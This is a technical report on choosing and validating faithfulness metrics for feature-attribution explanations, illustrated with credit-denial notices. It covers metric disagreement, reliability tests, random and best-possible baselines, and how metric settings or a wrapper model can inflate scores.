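Metrics could disagree because researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. Researchers might also agree on exactly what to measure but measure it with error, or share a general requirement that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this last reason best explains the disagreement among the eight metrics, and they call faithfulness "incompletely specified".

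One of their arguments is that the eight metrics define different quantities. All eight judge an explanation against the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs, but they differ in the claim they test, the altered inputs they test it on, and how they combine the results. Imperfect measurements of one quantity should converge as measurement improves, whereas these metrics would still disagree if every calculation were exact, as in the A-or-B case.

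Their other argument is that an explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, and a list of attributions doesn't come with one. A reader could take attributions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as predicted changes in the output, as a ranking, or just as a way to pick the top two features. Requiring the explanation to be accurate doesn't settle which reading is right, so that has to depend on how the explanation will be used.

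The argument from the metrics is weaker than it looks. Shanklin and colleagues include a metric in their scheme only if it assesses a fixed model through its outputs, so it is not surprising that the included metrics share a standard. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation would reject all eight metrics because of a disagreement about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues mention this rival view and limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric and explanation they studied. The argument from the explanations is the better reason to accept their conclusion, because it doesn't depend on which metrics they included.

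Other researchers think some metrics are simply flawed. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing metrics on several grounds, two of which show where the incomplete-specification view works and where it doesn't.

One criticism of metrics such as insertion AUC and AOPC is that they use only the order of the features. An explanation with attributions of 1, 2 and 3 gets the same score as one with 1, 1.1 and 100, because both rank the features in the same order. This is a serious defect if readers will rely on the sizes of the attributions. If they will see only a ranked list, as in a notice that gives reasons without numbers, the sizes don't affect whether the list is accurate. Whether the metric is suitable therefore depends on what the explanation claims, as Shanklin and colleagues would predict.

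Metrics that retrain the model can fail in a way that no intended use would justify. In these tests, evaluators remove the supposedly important features from all the data, train a new model on what is left, and treat a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the features mattered. Li and colleagues altered 70% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and covered the objects in the centre. In one version they also altered a small area at the edge whose position depended on the image's class. The model retrained on that version reached almost 90% accuracy because it had learned to read the class from the altered area. Retraining without this clue gave much lower accuracy, although both versions had covered the objects. The test is supposed to measure how much information the removal destroyed, but here it measured information that the removal had added. Shanklin and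 colleagues leave retraining metrics out of their scheme, so this result isn't a counterexample to their argument about context.

A metric is wrong for a claim if an explanation can score badly when the claim is true or well when it is false. Comprehensiveness fails this test for the claim that A is enough, but passes it for the claim that the output depends on A. A metric that fails for every claim anyone would make with the explanation is a bad metric. A metric that passes can still give misleading numbers, for example if the evaluator samples too few groups or the altered inputs are unlike anything the model was trained on.

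Li and colleagues propose using two new metrics together. One measures whether the features with attributions are predictive, and the other measures whether the explanation has found all the predictive features. They consider earlier metrics flawed, but they too test two claims separately.

### A credit denial with interacting factors

The bank procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine comes from researchers at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure picks the reasons for a notice by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the factors with the largest shares become the reasons. The scores are log-odds of default, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

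The researchers presented this as a way to select reasons, not as a faithfulness metric, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks notices of the same length exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. In that version, the evaluator replaces random groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, again with probabilities from the Shapley formula. A notice scores well if the risk score tends to fall further when the group includes more of the factors the notice names. A bank that uses the procedure has therefore chosen a faithfulness metric, even if unintentionally.

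Their example has four factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to the log-odds together but nothing alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each. A notice with two reasons therefore names delinquency and inquiries and omits history and utilisation, even though correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting delinquency or inquiries would. If the applicant is 3.5 above the lender's limit and her utilisation figure is wrong, correcting it would get her approved, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

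Other metrics would select other notices. The table shows the three of the six possible pairs of reasons that are best on at least one criterion. All numbers are in log-odds.

| Reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley shares | Sum of the falls from correcting each factor alone | Comprehensiveness (fall from correcting both) | Sufficiency (fall if only these remain; lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
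| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History, utilisation | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation, delinquency | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |

Delinquency and inquiries score highest on Shapley shares and sufficiency. History and utilisation have the largest effects when corrected singly, but an applicant who corrected both would gain only 4, because correcting either one removes their whole joint effect. Delinquency paired with either history or utilisation scores highest on comprehensiveness, and correcting both factors in such a pair would gain 7. Comprehensiveness therefore fits best if the notice is meant to help applicants who can fix two things, while the effects of single corrections are a better guide for applicants who can fix only one.

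Shanklin and colleagues find that the setting justifies one choice in the bank's procedure, a reference profile close to the standard for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and the reference should show her where she fell short. The regulatory support is weaker than these reasons, because only one of the CFPB's two example methods uses such a reference. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the approval standard, but the researchers' own illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

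The lending setting doesn't settle how to treat interactions between factors. Dividing a joint effect among factors avoids counting it in full for each one, but the rules don't make a factor's share the test of whether it is a principal reason. Helping applicants find errors is a reason to measure the effect of correcting one factor at a time, but this can miss a joint effect entirely. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, as in the A-or-B model, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender that uses Shapley shares has to justify them, but they don't offer a rule to replace them. They also leave for future work whether the setting justifies combining the comparisons with a correlation.

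### From the intended use to a metric

A validator can work from the explanation's use to a metric as follows.

1. Write down what readers will take the explanation to claim, in a sentence that could turn out to be false. For a notice, this might be "Replacing these two factors with the values of an applicant who just passed would lower the risk score more than replacing any other two."
2. Choose a metric that tests that sentence.
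   - If readers will use the sizes of the attributions, start with infidelity, or with faithfulness correlation if only the relative sizes matter.
   - If they will assume that the output depends on the named features, use comprehensiveness, or AOPC if they will rely on the whole ranking.
   - If they will ignore everything the explanation leaves out, use sufficiency, or insertion AUC for a ranking.
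   - If they care only about small changes near the current input, use PGI for the named features and PGU for the rest.
3. Match the comparisons to the claim. The sentence in step 1 fixes both the replacement values (those of an applicant who just passed) and the number of features to replace (two).
4. Decide whether the direction of a change matters and how to combine the results. If the notice should list only factors that raised the risk, a metric that ignores direction is unsuitable.
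5. Try the metric on a model small enough to work out by hand, such as the A-or-B model, with one explanation that satisfies the claim and one that doesn't. If the wrong one scores as well or better, go back to step 2.
6. If readers will take the explanation to make two claims, score them separately and set a pass mark for each. An average of the two scores could let an explanation through on the strength of one true claim.

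## Checking that the metric itself can be trusted

A validator who has matched a metric to the claim in her notices still doesn't know whether its scores are reliable. If an explanation's score changes from 0.45 to 0.65 between runs, or changes that much when she uses a different replacement value, whether it passes a 0.55 threshold depends partly on luck.

Nobody knows the true quality of an ordinary model's explanations, so there is nothing to compare a metric's scores with. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, conclude that evaluators therefore can't establish a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to. They can still test its reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results. An unreliable metric is no basis for passing or failing anything, but reliability doesn't guarantee that a metric measures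 the right thing.

### Agreement between inputs and between metrics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its checks from psychometrics, the measurement of people's abilities and traits. If several psychologists give the same tests to one patient, their results should agree. Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as a psychologist and each explainer as a test, so a reliable metric should rank the explainers in roughly the same order on every image.

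They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs for 10,000 test images with four explainers, one of them a version of SHAP. As a control they added an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using the model at all. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the rankings differ from image to image, and Dₑ is how much they would differ by chance. Identical rankings give a value of 1, and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

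| Metric | Average colour as replacement | Random colours as replacement | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most important pixels first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important pixels first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The AOPC figures are for 100 replaced pixels. Even the best value, 0.48, means the rankings disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. The Faithfulness Estimate never got above 0.18, though Tomsett and colleagues tested only 100 of the 1,024 pixels to save time, which may have added noise.

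A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is at fault. One explainer may really be better on photographs of frogs and another on photographs of ships, so even a perfect metric would rank them differently for the two subjects. Tomsett and colleagues admit that they can't separate the effects of the model, the explainer and the metric. In either case, a good average over past inputs doesn't guarantee that the next explanation will be faithful.

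They also checked whether metrics meant to measure the same thing agree. Across images, the correlation between the Faithfulness Estimate and AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for an explainer that uses the size of the gradient. The two orders of removal produced opposite rankings of the explainers. When the least important pixels are removed first, a good explanation should leave the output nearly unchanged. The edge detector did best on this test because it gives low importance to large areas of a single colour, and painting these over with the average colour removes little information. A validator who used only this test would have approved the edge detector as an explanation, even though its output contains no information about the model.

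These results come from one model and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only as evidence that metrics can be unreliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got much better agreement with a metric that doesn't remove anything. They arranged four photographs in a square mosaic, two of the class to be explained and two of other classes, and scored each explainer by the share of its positive attribution that fell on the class to be explained. For ResNet50, a large network, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics drawn from 1,000 classes. For VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. An alpha published for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and a validator should calculate her own.

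Reliability isn't enough. Fresz and colleagues point out that an explainer could get a perfect score on the same metric by putting all its importance on a single pixel, which would tell the reader nothing useful.

### Whether worse explanations get worse scores

Another check is to damage explanations on purpose and see whether the score falls. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). They started with correct attributions for a logistic regression on synthetic data, then shuffled them so that a growing share of inputs had another input's explanation.

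They tried three metrics. The first removes features in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance declines. Its score got steadily worse with more shuffling, as it should. The second compares whole sets of explanations, and its scores were almost the same with no shuffling as with half. The third, PGI, didn't fall steadily either. The three metrics' rankings of explainers also showed little agreement on five tabular datasets.

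A lender can use the shuffling test without knowing the correct attributions. If the explanations carry information about individual applicants, the average score should drop as the validator swaps more explanations between applicants. The test is less useful if the model relies on much the same features for everyone, because a swapped explanation would then be nearly as good as the original.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, turn the idea into a number. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that, given two explanations of the same output, it gives the better score to the more faithful one:

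D(F) = P(F scores u better than v | u is more faithful than v)

Chan and colleagues estimate diagnosticity without needing to know beforehand which explanation in a pair is more faithful. They take u from a real explainer and fill v with random importance values. The random values have no connection to the model, so u is very likely more faithful. In some pairs v will still be more faithful, but if the chance of this is below 5%, the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true diagnosticity. Chan and colleagues assume that this chance is small and don't measure it.

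They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). The percentages below are averages over the datasets.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added in order of importance | 73% | 75% | 87 |
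| Correlation as each word is removed alone | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the predicted class changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8% | 10% | 1 |

The 8% in the last row is lower than a coin toss would score because most of those pairs are ties, which count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score 0. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and need few model runs.

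The fourth row is the Faithfulness Estimate applied to words, and its result probably overstates how well the metric works. Chan and colleagues used six explainer variants. One of them, feature ablation, gets a perfect correlation by construction, so it should win almost every pair. If it supplied a sixth of the pairs, the metric gave the other explainers the better score in only about 60% of their pairs for BERT and 65% for the CNN, compared with 50% for random guessing.

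Comparing explanations with random values is also a weak test of a metric. A metric that can distinguish LIME from random numbers may still be unable to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one, which is usually what a pass mark has to do.

A metric with a diagnosticity of 76% can be good enough to approve an explainer but too weak to reject a single notice. When a validator judges explanations one at a time, about a quarter of the comparisons with random values will come out wrong or tied. But if she judges an explainer by the majority of 25 independent comparisons, each right 76% of the time, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time.

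### Small changes and large ones

Chan and colleagues change the explanation and keep the model and input the same. Hedström and colleagues do the reverse in a framework called MetaQuantus, which tests for two ways a metric can fail:

- **Noise resilience:** the score should hold when the input or the model's parameters change so little that the prediction stays the same.
- **Adversary reactivity:** the score should change markedly when the disturbance is large enough to disrupt the model's behaviour.

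One way to check a faithfulness metric is to disturb the input and the model rather than the explanation, because the effect on the prediction shows how strong each disturbance is. There is no equivalent way to tell whether a change to an explanation is small or large.

A metric must hold steady under small disturbances and change under large ones. One that always returned 0.55 would meet only the first requirement, and one that returned a random number would meet only the second. Meeting both still doesn't establish validity. A metric that ignored the explanation and returned the model's confidence would do so, for example. Swapping explanations between applicants would reveal the problem, because the score would stay exactly the same.

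### A different replacement value, a different winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explainers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits: layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network to the pixels; saliency, which uses gradients; and Kernel SHAP. The metric replaces pixels in order of importance and takes the area under the curve of the model's output, so a lower score is better.

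| Explainer | Pixels replaced with uniform noise | Pixels replaced with a blurred version |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Saliency ranks first and LRP last when the replacement is noise, but LRP ranks first when the replacement is blurring. Researchers commonly use both, so someone who wanted LRP to rank first could choose blurring and cite respectable papers in support.

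Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for favourable settings. They allowed 18 combinations of three kinds of replacement, three sizes for the group of pixels replaced at each step, and attributions with or without rescaling. All of these choices were common in the literature. Choosing the best combination for each explainer cut its score on MNIST by about two-thirds, to 7.86 for LRP, 6.80 for saliency and 8.01 for Kernel SHAP. With a pass mark of 10, all three would have failed before the search and passed after it. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three explainers come first. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, saliency stayed ahead in each comparison they published.

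PGI has the same weakness on tabular data. Barr and colleagues varied k, the number of top features that receive noise, for a spam-detection model. They compared versions of one explainer that differed only in the reference input. One version had the highest PGI up to k = 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. With one type of noise, random explanations ranked above one of the real ones.

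As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Over all their datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, where lower is better. The gap between LRP and Kernel SHAP is tiny compared with the variation in their ranks between settings. The procedure takes a lot of computing, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

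A validator also can't use an average rank to decide whether an explainer is good enough, since one explainer will come first even if all of them are bad. For a pass mark, she could require the explainer to pass under every combination in the same set.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Replacement values matter so much partly because they create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose an applicant is 22 and has a two-year credit history. If the evaluator replaces the two years with the average of 15, the model receives an applicant who started borrowing at age seven. No such person was in the training data, so training didn't determine what the model should output for her.

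Two models could predict the same risk for every real applicant but different risks for the altered one. If both predict 0.6 for the real applicant, but the first predicts 0.1 for the altered one and the second predicts 0.9, the drop from removing credit history is 0.5 for the first model and −0.3 for the second. The same explanation could then look faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

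Categorical features cause a similar problem. Software often splits a feature such as housing status into separate yes/no columns for owner, tenant and other. Replacing one column at a time can produce an applicant with no housing status, or with two. Barr and colleagues found that removing such columns separately gave erratic results, with performance sometimes rising as more features were removed. Treating each category as one feature brought the performance curves closer to the steady decline the researchers expected.

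In images, even a mild replacement can fail to remove the information in the pixels it replaces. Tomsett and colleagues observe that painting the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it. Zero is a poor replacement value for pictures with a black background because the background pixels are already black.

None of the proposed repairs is fully satisfactory. An evaluator can stop after removing a few features, before the input becomes too strange, but then has to choose the stopping point. Some researchers suggest training the model on masked inputs so that it learns to handle them, but retraining an existing model produces a different model from the one the lender uses. A validator can at least draw replacement values from real applicants, replace linked features together, and check a sample of the altered inputs for combinations of values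 that no real person could have.

### Random explanations that beat real ones

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much someone could improve an explanation's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without making the explanation better.

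They reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both metrics. Adding the two then gives

[s(x) − s(x without R)] + [s(R only) − s(x)] = s(R only) − s(x without R)

where R is the set of named words. The sum can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when the model is certain of its prediction given only the named words and rules it out given only the rest.

Hsia and colleagues wrapped a film-review classifier in a second program that detects whether its input is a whole review, only the words named in the explanation, or only the remaining words. The difference is easy to learn because a review with most of its words missing doesn't look like a review. Given a whole review, the program returns the classifier's normal output. Given only the named words, it returns a confidence of 1 in the original prediction, and given only the remaining words, it returns 0.

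| Explanation | Sum of both metrics, original classifier | Sum of both metrics, with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | −0.05 | 0.77 |
| Attention | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.82 |

With the wrapper, random words scored 0.77, more than twice LIME's score on the classifier without it. The wrapper did not change the classifier's accuracy on whole reviews, so testing its predictions on them would not have detected the wrapper.

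This attack requires control over the model, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a wrapper by accident. The risk is greatest when one vendor supplies the model, the explainer and the faithfulness report. A lender in that position should run the test itself, with replacement values it hasn't told the vendor about. Values from real applicants also help, because they make altered inputs harder to recognise. Searching through ordinary settings, as Wickstrøm and colleagues did, is probably the more common danger, since it requires no tampering and can happen without intent to deceive.

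### Random samples and repeat runs

Infidelity and faithfulness correlation usually sample the changes to the input at random, so their scores can vary from run to run. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If the squared errors in an infidelity calculation have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is 0.04 with 25 samples and 0.01 with 400. An explanation whose true infidelity is 0.02 below the maximum allowed could easily fail with 25 samples.

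Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured this noise for a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They repeatedly calculated infidelity using 20 to 640 random changes per image. The ranges for different explainers overlapped heavily, so they needed large samples to tell the explainers apart. The true noise is larger than they measured, because their repeated draws came from a single pool of 640 changes and shared many of them.

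One proposed metric uses no random sampling. It replaces features one after another, in order of importance and then in reverse. At each step, it multiplies the sign of the attribution, the sign of the change in the feature, and the change in the output. Suppose an explanation gives debt a positive attribution, meaning that more debt raises the risk score. For an applicant with less debt than average, replacing her debt with the average raises both the debt and the score. All three terms are positive, so the product counts in the explanation's favour. For an applicant with more debt than average, the replacement lowers both, and the two minus signs cancel, so the product is again positive. A metric that counted only a fall in the output as a sign of faithfulness would have rated the explanation lower for the first applicant.

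The new metric needed 40 model runs per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, and was typically about ten times faster. It also gives the same score every time, but that doesn't make the score right. The score still depends on the chosen replacement value, here the average, and this dependence can be easy to miss when repeated runs agree. Iselborn and colleagues also acknowledge that the metric is less accurate on images.

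The new metric and infidelity didn't always agree either. Lower infidelity is better, but so is a higher score on the new metric, so the two agree when their correlation is negative. Across different settings of LIME, the correlation was −0.83 for a linear credit model but +0.70 for a neural network trained on the same data. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to infidelity, partly because its scores fell within a very narrow range. They may be right, but the evidence is their own, and they designed the new metric.

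### What to write down before seeing a score

A validator can prevent most of the manipulation described above, including her own, by recording her choices before anyone runs the metric on the explanations she has to judge. She can use a separate set of inputs to try things out. The record should cover:

1. **The formula and the output.** Name the exact version of the metric, including details such as whether AOPC counts the untouched input, and say whether the output is a probability or log-odds.
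2. **The replacement values.** Give the values and the reason for them, and list the features that have to change together.
3. **The size and number of steps.** State how many features to replace at a time, how many in total, and whether to rescale the attributions first.
4. **The sampling.** Set the number of random changes, the random seeds, and the largest acceptable difference between repeat runs. If the trial runs differ by more than that, increase the number of changes before the real test.
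5. **The inputs and the averaging.** Say which cases to score, how to combine them, and what to do with an undefined score, such as a correlation when all the drops are equal.
6. **The alternatives.** List the other settings that a reasonable colleague might have chosen, and decide whether the explainer has to pass under all of them.
7. **The checks on the metric.** Decide how often it must score real explanations above random ones, and how far the average must fall when explanations are swapped between applicants. If it fails on the trial inputs, choose another metric.
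8. **The versions.** Record the version of the model, the explainer and the software, along with the explainer's own settings.

Anyone who has to change something after seeing the scores should keep both sets of results, write down the reason for the change, and repeat the test on inputs they haven't used.

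## Finding the scores of random and best possible explanations

Once the validator has fixed the metric and its settings, she can give 0.55 a meaning by scoring explanations whose quality she already knows. Random explanations give her a floor, the score an explainer could get without any information about the model. The best explanation she can find gives her a ceiling. The normalised score is the position of the real explanation's score between the two:

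normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

After rescaling, random explanations score 0 on average and the best possible explanation scores 1, even on metrics where a lower raw score is better. A negative score means the explanation did worse than the average random one.

Suppose an explanation has an AOPC of 0.55, meaning that the model's output falls by 0.55 on average as the evaluator removes features in order of importance. If random orders average 0.50 on that model and the best order gets 0.60, the normalised score is 0.05/0.10, or 0.50, which puts the explanation halfway between chance and the best possible score. On another model, where random orders average 0.10 and the best order gets 0.56, the same AOPC gives a normalised score of 0.45/0.46, or 0.98, which is close to the best possible score.

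### Shuffled attributions

To find how random explanations score, the validator shuffles the attribution values among the features, scores the result, and repeats this many times. This takes almost no extra compute for the Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates attributions with the drops in the model's output from removing one feature at a time. Those drops don't depend on the attributions, so she can reuse them for every shuffle. AOPC needs new model runs for each new feature order.

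For a correlation, she can also work out the floor by hand. The scores of the shuffled lists have a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(d−1), where d is the number of features. To see why, subtract the mean from each list and rescale it so its squares add up to 1. The correlation is then the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. When v is shuffled, the squared value in any position averages 1/d. The product of the values in any two positions averages −1/[d(d−1)], because the values add up to 0. The variance of the sum is therefore 1/d + 1/[d(d−1)], which equals 1/(d−1).

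| Features | Standard deviation of shuffled scores | Distance of 0.55 above chance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.5 |

With five evenly spaced attributions and drops, 21 of the 120 possible orders score 0.55 or more. With eight, as in the example in the first section, between 5 and 10 per cent of the 40,320 possible orders score that high. If a lender based 20 notices on shuffled eight-feature lists, it could expect one or two of the lists to score at least 0.55.

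A score averaged over many applicants varies much less by chance than a single applicant's score. If the validator shuffles the eight attributions separately for each of 100 applicants, the average score has a standard deviation of 0.038, so an average of 0.55 is more than 14 standard deviations above chance. A score of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence about a single notice, but an average of 0.55 over 100 applicants is very strong evidence that the explainer does better than chance. Doing better than chance is a low standard, though, since an average of 0.15 would also be about four standard deviations above chance.

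### Why sampling more groups doesn't help

Faithfulness correlation removes features in groups, and there are usually many groups to choose from. For example, *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces an explainer, used 100 runs with groups of six features. In an additive model, where removing a given feature always lowers the output by the same amount, these groups are not independent tests, so we can't assume that using more of them leaves less room for luck.

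Let aᵢ be a feature's attribution and Δᵢ the drop from removing it. In an additive model, the drop for a group is the sum of the drops for its features. Across all groups of n features, the covariance between a group's total attribution and its total drop is

n(d−n) / [d(d−1)] × Σ(aᵢ − ā)(Δᵢ − Δ̄)

The covariance of the two totals and both of their variances contain the factor n(d−n)/[d(d−1)]. This factor cancels when the covariance is divided by the standard deviations, leaving the correlation over single features. An eight-feature explanation that scores 0.55 on the Faithfulness Estimate therefore also scores 0.55 over all 28 pairs and over all 70 groups of four.

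The spread of chance scores is also unchanged. A validator who treated the 70 groups as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 1/√69, or 0.12, and conclude that 0.55 was 4.6 standard deviations above chance. The correct figure is still 1.5. Sampling more groups makes her estimate of the score over all groups more precise, but eight shuffled numbers are still just as likely to correlate with the eight drops by chance.

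### Dummy explainers

An explainer can score higher than random numbers without using any information about the model, for example by picking out features that matter to most models. Dummy explainers, which are deliberately uninformative, test for this. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues scored nine real explainers and three dummies on 14 metrics, including six for faithfulness. The dummies were a random map, an edge detector, and a blob that always marks the centre of the image as most important. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet with two networks, and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one.

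No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummy explanations low on every model and dataset. Two metrics that remove the most important pixels or patches ranked the random map highly for ResNet-50. A third metric, which checks whether the output rises as features are added in order of importance, ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on another. Stassin and colleagues treat these results as evidence against the metrics. The results are also a reason to measure a random map's score before judging an explainer, since a validator needs to know if a score of 0.55 is only 0.05 above random.

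A lender can make a similar dummy explanation by averaging the attributions over all applicants and giving everyone that average. An explainer that doesn't score higher than this may have found what the model relies on in general, but it has added nothing about the individual applicant. If several dummy explanations are available, the highest of their scores is the safest minimum, because a real explanation should beat every uninformative one.

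The random explanation used as a floor must also be the same size as the explanation being scored. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that name single words with ones that name whole phrases. Removing more words usually changes the output more, so its random baseline removes as many words as the phrase explanations do on average. Likewise, a notice that gives four reasons must be compared with four randomly chosen factors.

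### Turning the explanation upside down

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose a cheaper reference point that needs only one extra score. They reverse the explanation, so that the feature with the highest attribution gets the lowest value, the feature with the second-highest gets the second-lowest, and so on. For example, attributions of 4, 3 and 1 for debt, income and age become 1, 3 and 4. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two scores:

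QGE = score of the explanation − score of its reverse

A gap near 0 suggests that the explanation is no better than average, and a large positive gap suggests that it beats most alternatives.

For AOPC on an additive model, half the gap between the scores of the best order and its reverse equals the best order's distance above chance. In the linear model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the correct order scores 0.75, its reverse scores 0.50, and random orders average 0.625, exactly halfway between them. Interactions between features break this symmetry. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 if either of its first two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of its last two is. The best order scores 0.60 and its reverse 0.40, but random orders average 0.42. Half the gap is 0.10, while the best order's true distance above chance is 0.18.

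Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested the method on two small datasets by scoring every possible feature order (3,628,800 for ten features and 362,880 for nine). With ten features, the gap ranked 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as the original score. Subtracting the average score of random explanations instead matched that result only when the average included more than six of them. On larger image and text datasets, the gap also preserved the ranking better than a comparison with one random explanation. But for faithfulness correlation, it improved the rank correlation by less than 0.01, which they attribute to the metric's instability.

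The advantage over random explanations depends on drawing new random explanations for each explanation being scored. If the validator computes one floor from random explanations for an applicant and subtracts it from the score of every explanation of that decision, their ranking can't change, however few random explanations she used.

When the metric is a correlation, the gap is also little help in judging whether a score could be due to chance. Reversing evenly spaced attributions only changes the sign of the correlation, so an explanation that scores 0.55 has a gap of 1.10 whether it has five features or 100. Reversal is a useful quick check when running the model takes a lot of compute, but shuffling is needed to see how often a random explanation would score as well.

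### Ceilings that need no search

The Faithfulness Estimate has a ceiling of 1, which feature ablation reaches by construction. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves the equivalent result for a version that correlates ranks. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, normalising leaves scores unchanged, so the spread of scores from random explanations is a more useful reference for this metric.

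For metrics that remove groups of features, ordinary regression can find the ceiling. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, notes that the attributions with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares solution. The same idea works for faithfulness correlation:

1. Record which features each group contains and how far the output drops when the group is removed.
2. Regress the drops on a set of yes/no columns, one for each feature, that mark whether the group contains it.
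3. Correlate the drops that the regression predicts with the actual drops. No list of attributions can score higher on those groups.

For the four-feature model in the first section, this gives the ceiling of 0.58 over pairs of features. If the groups include every combination of one size, the chance spread is multiplied by the ceiling, so here it falls from 1/√3, or about 0.58, to 0.33. The number of groups should be much larger than the number of features, because with too few groups the regression can fit the drops perfectly and give a ceiling of 1 for any model.

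The best possible score needs to be found separately for each metric. On the same pairs, the exact Shapley values reach the maximum correlation but have an infidelity of 0.06, while attributions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 get the lowest possible infidelity, 0.02. *DeepFaith* (2025) claims that, under stated conditions, one explanation is optimal for a set of correlation, infidelity and removal metrics. Those conditions can't hold for every model and setting, because in the four-feature model, any attributions that score 1 when features are removed one at a time score 0 when features are removed in pairs.

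### Searching for the best order

AOPC depends on the order in which the evaluator removes the features, so its highest possible value is the score of the best order. Edin and colleagues find this value exactly by trying every order. That becomes impractical for long inputs, since even twelve features have 479,001,600 orders.

If the replacement values are fixed, the validator can use a much faster exact method, because the output depends only on which features are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve features have only 4,096 possible sets of missing features, so the validator can run the model once for each set and then work upwards from the smallest sets. The best total for a set is the fall in output for that set plus the best total among the sets made by taking one feature out of it. The best total for all twelve features, divided by 12, is the ceiling. The same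 outputs give the exact floor, which is the average fall for sets of each size, averaged over the sizes. Twenty features need about a million model runs, which is often feasible for a tabular credit model.

If a notice names a fixed number of reasons, the validator only needs to find the best set of that size. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searched for explanations this way, optimising sufficiency and comprehensiveness at several fixed fractions of a text. If a lender uses 20 factors and gives four reasons per notice, the validator has only 4,845 combinations to try.

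Longer inputs need an approximation called beam search:

1. Try removing each feature alone, and keep the B removals that lower the output most.
2. Extend each of these by every remaining feature, and add the new fall to the running total.
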